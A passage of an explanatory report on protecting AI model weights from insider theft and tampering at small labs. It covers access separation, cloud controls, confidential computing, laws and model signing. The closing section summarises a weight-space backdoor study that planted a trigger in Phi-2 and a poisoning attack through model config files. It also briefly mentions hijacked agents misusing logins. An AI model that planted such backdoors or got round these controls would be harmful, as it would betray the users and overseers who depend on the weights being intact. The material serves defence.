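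Large developers also have trouble enforcing their own rules. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. In the same month, Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, that most leading labs were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, and that some were much lower. The estimate was informal, but Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US labs to be able to reach SL5 by about 2028. Thiergart also said that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids, so a five-person lab that removes weights from its laptops would be ahead of those labs in that respect.

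The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends stronger security across the industry, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. It also recommends controls that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers cannot get around. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not.

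Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including concerning behavior by staff or AI systems. A small lab could use AI to read its download logs every night, which would be hard to get a person to do. Anyone whose downloads the AI checks must not control its instructions, as with an AI code reviewer.

### Running the model without handing over the weights

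A lab can also reduce how often it needs a second person by limiting who can copy the weights, since most work does not require the files. RAND describes three ways to do this at SL3.

A narrow interface is a program that performs only certain operations on the weights, and the researcher never sees the weights. For ordinary use, it accepts text and returns text. For further training, it can accept inputs and return the results of the model's last layer, then accept corrections to those results and calculate how they affect the inputs.

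An interface that is even slightly too flexible can expose the weights. If a function returns a single weight, someone can copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights if the interface lets them write their own formula for scoring the model's errors. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access, so a narrow interface may be too restrictive for a lab whose research depends on that software.

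Another option lets researchers run any code on a protected server but limits how much data can come out. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, enough for roughly 65,000 words of logs and results. How well this works depends on the size of the model. RAND advises assuming that a thief could store each weight in 4 bits, a quarter of the size used in the common format, and still have a good model. As a safety margin, it also suggests assuming that the useful part is no more than a tenth of the stored file.

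| Model | Time to copy every weight at 4 bits | Time to copy a tenth of the stored file |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion weights | 57 years | 23 years |
| 8 billion weights | 14 months | 5.5 months |
| 125 million weights | 6.5 days | 2.6 days |

The limit makes copying the largest model impractical but barely delays someone copying the smallest. Small labs often train small models, so they should calculate how long copying their own would take before relying on a limit. The limit must also apply to the combined traffic of all accounts and connections, because five accounts with separate limits can copy data five times as fast as one. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

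The remaining option is a computer with no network connection and no working ports, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Researchers can then use the weights freely. For a lab whose model runs on one machine, this may be the cheapest of the three options, but someone has to make sure that nobody carries in a drive, and a researcher alone in the building at night would have no one else to check them.

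All three options also help protect against a confused or hijacked AI agent. An agent using Alice's login can do only what the interface or the room allows Alice to do, so it can't simply copy the checkpoint.

### Confidential computing, and who the lab must still trust

Even with a narrow interface, the administrator of the server it runs on can ordinarily read the decrypted weights in the server's memory. Confidential computing runs the program in a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the administrator cannot read.

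In the five-person lab, it might work like this:

1. Alice writes the program that runs the model and Bob reviews it. Both digitally sign the exact version they agreed on.
2. The processor starts the program in the sealed area and creates an encryption key that never leaves it.
3. The processor issues a signed statement identifying the program. The lab's key system checks that it is the version Alice and Bob signed.
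4. If it matches, the lab encrypts a copy of the weights so that only the sealed area can open it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and sends out only the model's answers.

This closes much of the gap that divided keys leave, because the weights stay protected while the model is running. It is also more convenient, since Alice and Bob approve a program once and the lab can then start it on as many servers as it needs without asking them again. The method suits a finished model much better than research, where the code changes several times a day and each version would need two signatures.

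RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though the technology for AI chips was still immature in mid-2024. Major cloud providers have since begun renting out AI chips that support it. Under RAND's conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights, the sealed area must resist physical attacks, the key must exist only inside that area, and the area must run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights.

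The lab must still trust several people:

- **Alice and Bob**, who could together sign a program that sends the weights out. If the system accepts one signature, either of them could do it alone.
- **The chip's manufacturer and the data center's staff.** RAND noted that the AI chips available at the time had no protection against physical attacks on the sealed area.
- **Anyone who can reach the weights before step 4.** If the training cluster holds a readable copy, its administrator can take that one.
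- **Whoever controls the key system**, because they could change which programs it accepts.

A sealed copy is also a poor backup. If the processor holding the only key fails, nobody can open the copy, so the lab still needs another copy encrypted with a divided key. Hiding the weights also doesn't prevent all theft. Someone with extensive access to the model can train an imitation on its answers. This method, called distillation, is among the 38 attack vectors RAND lists.

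### Which laws reach a small lab

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving the government power to check their claims. The act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

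SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A theft of weights counts as a serious incident only if it leads to death or injury.

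A small lab will rarely come near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million hours of chip time and cost about $139 million. Arcee spent $20 million on four models, including salaries. Even if it had spent all of that on chips for one model, it would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the threshold.

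A model can be important and still fall below the threshold. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. In a forum post about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. A commenter pointed out in reply that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most", and a single model above the threshold is enough to bring a developer under the law.

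A startup with Anthropic's know-how could therefore train a leading model without SB 53 applying to it. Few startups have that know-how, but some may be able to afford the training. Mirendil raised $1 billion, several times the estimated cost of reaching the threshold. backslashN worries that the disclosure also undermines proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

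The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires developers who offer such a model in the EU to secure it. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice agree to keep a register of where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights, limit who and what can access them, and check the backgrounds of people with access. They also agree to use confidential computing where appropriate.

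The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways, but being small does not by itself excuse a company from protecting its weights. An exception for less capable models is likely to matter more. The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. Many small labs' models would qualify, even if they are valuable to the labs that trained them.

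The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and involves only large companies. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic recommends in its policy that whoever decides which developers must prove their systems safe should try to spare smaller ones "unnecessary compliance burden".

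These rules will therefore usually not require the five-person lab to separate control over its checkpoints. Pressure to do so is more likely to come from customers who ask for a SOC 2 report or from a defense contract that requires CMMC, but neither necessarily covers the weights. An investor who wants two people to approve every copy should write that into the funding agreement, along with the right to see the log.

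## An arrangement for a lab of five, and for two, three and ten

The five-person lab can build most of its protection from features that its cloud provider and code host already sell, which in this design are Amazon Web Services (AWS) and GitHub. The design is meant to stop anyone from taking or altering a stored checkpoint alone, stop anyone in the lab from erasing the record of an attempt, and let work continue when any one person is away. Checkpoints from a run still in progress are less protected because the people who repair the servers can access them.

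### Who holds what

Alice and Bob run the servers. Carl and Dana, the founder, approve releases, and Erin reviews the log. Two outsiders help them: a director who sits on the company's board but does not work at the lab, and a security firm. The lab uses four cloud accounts:

- The training account contains the cluster and the last few readable checkpoints.
- The vault account contains every checkpoint the lab decides to keep, in encrypted form, and a server that can open them. Nobody logs in to this account, and only approved jobs run there.
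- The log account belongs to the security firm.
- The management account controls the training and vault accounts. The lab seals its login and opens it only for rare changes.

| Person | READ | RELEASE | ADMIN | LOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Recent checkpoints on the cluster | No | Training account; password for the sealed login | View only |
| Bob | Recent checkpoints on the cluster | No | Training account; password for the sealed login | View only |
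| Carl | No | Yes | Password for the sealed login | View only |
| Dana (founder) | No | Yes | Password for the sealed login | View only |
| Erin | No | No | Password for the sealed login | View only; weekly review |
| Outside director | No | No | Second factor for the sealed login | No |
| Security firm | No | No | No | Owns the log account |

Alice and Bob can cover for each other, and so can Carl and Dana. Keeping READ and RELEASE separate when one person is away takes at least four people. Nobody has standing permission to read the vault. The release job has that permission, and it runs only after someone other than the requester approves it. Carl, Dana and Erin can still do research by submitting reviewed code to the cluster and querying the running model.

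### How the pieces work, and how an administrator could undo them

A release is an automated job on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the lab can name up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and one of them must approve the job before it starts. Until then, the job cannot use the passwords that GitHub stores for it, including the one that starts the release server. A separate setting stops people from approving jobs they started. Administrators can bypass these rules by default, as they can with protected branches, so the lab should turn the bypass off and seal its GitHub owner account too.

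The lab also has to pay for GitHub's Enterprise plan, because the Free, Pro and Team plans don't include required reviewers for private repositories (GitHub, *Reviewing deployments*). The release server has to be in the vault account, because Alice or Bob could read the decrypted checkpoint on any server they administer.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes that prevent a stored file from being deleted before a set date. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can still delete the file, and the web console uses that permission automatically. In compliance mode, not even the account's owner can delete the file or shorten the period. The only way to delete the file early is to close the account, so the lab also needs a policy that forbids closing it. AWS applies such a policy itself in a new version of its service that it is introducing to a limited number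 of customers.

Compliance mode suits both the vault and the log. If someone locks the wrong file, the lab has to keep paying to store it, but 90 days of storage for an 800-gigabyte checkpoint costs about $48 at two cents per gigabyte a month. Anyone with write access can still upload a new version under the same name. The old version survives, but a program that loads the latest version would get the substitute, so the lab's programs should request a specific version and check its hash.

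For encryption keys, AWS's *Default key policy* distinguishes key administrators, who manage a key, from key users, who can decrypt with it. AWS warns that key administrators can edit the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. The default policy also lets the account's administrators grant access to the key, but AWS publishes alternative wording that limits this power to the account's owner login. In the lab's vault account, the release job is the only key user, and managing the key requires the sealed login.

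Key administrators can also schedule a key for deletion. Without the key, the checkpoints would be unreadable even if Object Lock preserved every file. The training program therefore encrypts two copies of each checkpoint's own key, one with the AWS key and the other with a master key split among Bob, Dana and Erin so that any two of them can reconstruct it.

AWS can record activity in all of an organization's accounts. People in the member accounts (here, training and vault) cannot turn off or change the recording, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. The lab sends the log to storage that the security firm owns. By default the log covers changes to settings but not downloads of individual files, so the lab must turn on the recording of downloads, which costs extra. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises startups to turn this on for sensitive data. Someone in the management account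 could stop the recording but could not delete entries already in the firm's storage. Erin can check on the firm using the signed hashes described in AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, which show whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file.

Service control policies limit what anyone in a member account can do, including its administrators. The lab uses them to stop Alice and Bob from opening new routes to the internet. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the policies do not affect the management account, so this protection also depends on the sealed login.

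AWS also has a ready-made approval system, but it doesn't cover ordinary downloads. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists protected operations for backup vaults and payment keys. The lab can use the system to protect a backup copy of its checkpoints. If an intruder takes over the lab's main accounts, someone can request access to the backup from a separate recovery account, and a team of approvers will vote on the request. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing that team in a second organization, which gives the lab one more owner login to seal.

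Any change to the approval team needs the team's own approval, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. But a person who managed the approvers' logins could reset them and vote in their place until February, when AWS began emailing each approver a six-digit code to enter with their vote (AWS, 2026). The code offers little protection if the same person also runs the lab's email, so approvers should use addresses that no colleague controls. Other vendors have similar features, including Snowflake, whose data-storage platform also requires a second person to approve changes to the approval settings (*Aug 4, 2026*, 2026).

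### A routine training run

Bob starts a three-week run on a Tuesday, using code that Carl has reviewed. Every hour the program saves a checkpoint to the cluster and deletes all but the latest three. Once a day it also sends an encrypted checkpoint to the vault, where a 90-day lock applies, and records the checkpoint's hash. None of this needs approval. By the end of the run the vault holds 21 checkpoints of 800 gigabytes each, which cost about $336 a month to store.

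At 3 a.m. on the second Friday, a server fails, and Alice restarts the run by herself from the latest checkpoint on the cluster. On Monday the researchers discover that a bad batch of data had already damaged the model on Thursday. The cluster no longer has a checkpoint from before then, so Alice requests Wednesday's from the vault. Carl confirms that the destination is the training cluster and approves the request. Waiting for his approval might add an hour to the four days of training the lab has to repeat.

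### A copy for a partner

Suppose the lab has agreed to let another company run its finished model.

1. Alice submits a request that names the checkpoint's hash, the partner, the reason and the partner's public encryption key. All five researchers get a message.
2. A timer holds the job for at least four hours after the request, so that anyone can object. GitHub allows such timers to run for up to 30 days.
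3. Carl calls the partner on a number he already has and confirms the encryption key. An intruder using Alice's account could have substituted a different key. Carl then approves the request.
4. The release server decrypts the checkpoint, encrypts it again with the partner's key and sends it.
5. On Monday, Erin matches the download in the security firm's log with the request and the approval on GitHub.

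From then on the partner's staff control that copy, and none of the lab's safeguards apply to it.

### An attempt to take the weights and erase the record

Now suppose Alice wants to take the model to a competitor, or that an intruder has taken over her account.

| What Alice tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copying a checkpoint from the vault | AWS refuses. Even with the file, she could not decrypt it. |
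| Requesting a release to her own server and approving it | GitHub rejects her approval, and everyone sees the request. |
| Changing the release job so that it skips approval | Another researcher has to approve the change to the code. |
| Opening a new internet route from the training account | A service control policy blocks it. |
| Resetting the password of the sealed login | All five researchers get the email, and she lacks the director's second factor. |
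| Deleting the log | The security firm owns the storage, and the lock prevents deletion. |
| Copying the newest checkpoint from the cluster | She can read it, because she administers the servers. |

Only the last attempt gets her any weights, and she still has to move them out of the cluster. The lab sends all of the cluster's outgoing traffic through a gateway limited to one gigabyte an hour, and only the sealed login can change the gateway. On RAND's cautious assumptions, a thief needs 80 to 200 gigabytes of this model, which would take Alice three to eight days to move. Erin's Monday review might come too late, so the security firm should also get an automatic alert on any day with unusually heavy traffic. For a model with 8 billion weights, the same limit would delay Alice by four hours at most, so the lab would have to set it far lower.

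AWS does not record what Alice does inside a server she administers, so the log might show a week of heavy traffic but not which file she copied. She could not remove that record, and her colleagues would have good reason to ask about the traffic.

### The sealed login

Every AWS account has an owner login, called the root user, with complete control. AWS recommends removing this login from member accounts, which leaves the lab with only the management account's root user. AWS also suggests giving one group the password and another the second factor, a device that proves who is signing in, so that signing in requires a person from each group.

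The lab also has to divide the ways of recovering the login. Anyone who receives its email can reset the password, and AWS advises against giving one person access to both that mailbox and the registered phone number. All five researchers get the email, so any of them could reset the password, but the others would see the attempt. The director holds the phone and a device that generates six-digit codes. A physical security key would protect better against fake login pages, but the director would have to bring it to the office.

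A spare code device stays in a sealed envelope at the lab's law firm, in case the director is unreachable. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if both devices are lost. Its advice on root users describes recovery through the mailbox and phone together, but *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* says that registering more than one device turns off recovery for a lost device. The lab should plan for the possibility that recovery might fail, but still keep the mailbox and phone with different people.

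If Erin needs to change a service control policy, she first sends everyone the exact change and the reason for it. The director calls a second researcher, on a number the director already has, to confirm the request. The director then reads Erin the code and watches her shared screen until she signs out. The lab has AWS alert all five researchers and the security firm whenever someone uses the login. Anyone who did not expect the alert calls the director at once.

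The administrator account for the lab's email system needs the same treatment. Otherwise its holder could reset Carl's GitHub password, sign in as Carl and approve their own release. Carl and Dana should also use physical security keys for GitHub, so that someone who controls their email still can't sign in as them.

The lab should test the sealed login regularly, because the director may change phones or forget where the device is. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends test approvals every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond. The lab can test the sealed login on the same day as these approvals.

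### Choosing the outsiders

Four kinds of outsider are realistic for a small lab. The response times here are estimates.

| Outsider | Conflict of interest | Competence | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director | The founder may have chosen them and may be able to remove them | Knows the business, but may not understand a technical change | Hours |
| Investor | May own part of a competitor, or want leverage in a dispute | Varies widely | Hours to days |
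| Contractor | Depends on the lab for income, and may work for competitors | Good, if they manage cloud systems for a living | Same working day |
| Security firm | The founder can cancel its contract | Good at judging logins and alerts, but not whether a release makes sense | Minutes, if the contract covers nights |

A director is a good choice to hold the second factor because they will rarely be needed, and the job mostly requires the confidence to refuse. They do not have to understand every policy change if they can find out who wants it and whether another researcher knows about it. A security firm is a better choice for the log, which needs someone who will respond at 3 a.m. An investor could hold the second factor instead of the director, but an investor who also backs a competitor should not own the log, because its file names, sizes and dates reveal what the lab is working on.

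One outsider could do both jobs more cheaply, but that outsider and one dishonest researcher could then take the model and close the log account. With two separate outsiders, that would take three people.

None of these outsiders needs access to the weights. The firm should get the log directly from AWS, since Dixon's auditors relied on invoices from the person they were supposed to check. The contract should require the firm to tell the director if anyone at the lab asks it to delete entries, close the account or stop watching.

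### Weekly hours and delays

The following estimate assumes that the system is already running and that most experiments never touch a stored checkpoint.

| Task | Assumption | Time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing changes to checkpoint and release code | 6 changes, 20 minutes each | 2 hours |
| Requesting and approving access to stored checkpoints | 4 requests, 10 minutes each for both people combined | 40 minutes |
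| Reviewing the log | Every Monday | 1 hour |
| Responding to alerts | 5 alerts, 6 minutes each | 30 minutes |
| Testing approvals, key shares and the sealed login | 6.5 hours every three months | 30 minutes |

The total is 4 hours and 40 minutes a week, or about 2.3 percent of the lab's time if each researcher works 40 hours a week. Code review is the largest and least certain item. If the lab changes its checkpoint code twice as often, the total rises to 6 hours and 40 minutes. Setup might also take one researcher three weeks.

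Most of the delay comes from waiting for a person. If Carl and Dana normally answer within an hour during the day, a request for an old checkpoint takes up to an hour, but one made at 10 p.m. may wait until morning. Copies for partners take at least four hours because of the timer, and opening the sealed login may take a day.

AWS requires at least three approvers and two approvals for requests involving the backup copy. Requests expire after 24 hours, and not responding counts as refusing. If each of three approvers has a 90 percent chance of answering in time, about one request in 36 will expire even though nobody objects. Adding a fourth approver reduces this to about one in 270.

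### Two, three and ten people

| | Two people | Three people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The other person | Either of the other two | One researcher and one server administrator |
| Who reviews the log | The security firm | Whoever took no part, or the firm | Someone who does no training |
| What happens when one person is away | The director approves, or releases wait | Releases continue, and the firm reviews the log | Everything continues |
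| People needed to take a stored checkpoint | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In a lab of two, both people must be able to repair the servers, so both can read recent checkpoints. They can still approve each other's releases, but neither can review the log independently because every release involves both of them. AWS's approval system for backups is a poor fit, because the lab would need outsiders to fill the approval team. If they have time for only part of the design, they should start with the sealed login and the outside log, which take little work each week and leave evidence if one partner acts against the other.

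Three people are too few to keep READ and RELEASE permanently apart, so the lab should let everyone both request and approve releases, but never the same release. The director should join the AWS approval team as a fourth approver. Otherwise, every researcher's request would need both of the others to approve it, and no recovery could go ahead while any of the three was on vacation.

A lab of ten can require three people for every release. GitHub needs only one approval per job, so the lab splits the release into two jobs with different lists of reviewers, and the last job holds the password. The requester must not be on either list. The other routes then need a third person as well, so the lab could put the director's code device in a safe that takes two people to open, and change the divided key from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5. With ten people, the lab can also choose a log reviewer who is not waiting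 for the results of an experiment.

### What stays unprotected

Alice and Carl could steal a stored checkpoint together in the five-person lab. Alice would request a copy for an invented partner, and Carl would approve it. Their colleagues would get the usual message but might not question the request in the four hours before the copy leaves. The lab could also require Erin's approval for copies that leave the company. These are rare, so the extra delay would matter little. Alice and Carl could not erase the record with or without this rule.

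Alice, Bob or anyone who takes over either of their accounts can also read the weights on the cluster while the model trains. The traffic limit only slows a theft, and confidential computing is practical mainly for a finished model.

Dana can override the whole arrangement. She can pressure Carl to approve a release, cancel the security firm's contract and, if she controls the board, replace the director. An investor can make this harder by requiring their consent to any change of director or security firm. Even if Dana removes the safeguards, she cannot delete existing entries in the locked log before they expire.

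### If the lab publishes its weights

A lab that publishes its weights no longer has to keep them secret, but its users still need to know that nobody has altered them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that protection against tampering has received less attention than secrecy, and count insiders among the main threats.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Phi-2 produce a chosen word in response to a trigger by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002 percent. This took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked. The chosen word was harmless and eight prompts are a small test, but a few routine questions would not be enough to find a change like this.

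A digital signature lets users detect changes made after the lab signed the model. The signing program computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes. Users recompute the hashes and check the signature, which an attacker cannot forge without control of the lab's signing identity. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing during training and checking whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalog since March 2025.

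The free tool Sigstore can tie each signature to a person or an automated job and record it in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this log as a defense against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The lab would have to watch the log for unexpected signatures. It should also make the release job the only accepted signer, so that every accepted signature needs two people. The lab can sign unannounced checkpoints with its own key to avoid a public entry.

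The signature should cover the templates and settings files that accompany a model as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire package and checking the signature when the model runs prevents that attack.

A signature does not show that the model was safe when the lab signed it. *BadEngram* (2026) tested a signature check that identified exactly the six groups of weights an attack had altered, but the same check would have accepted a model altered before signing or signed through a compromised system. The release job should therefore compare the checkpoint's hash with the one recorded at the end of training, and sign only if they match. This comparison cannot detect tampering during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed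 hash to compare them with. To catch that, the lab has to rely on reviewing the training code and data, and on testing the model's behavior before release.
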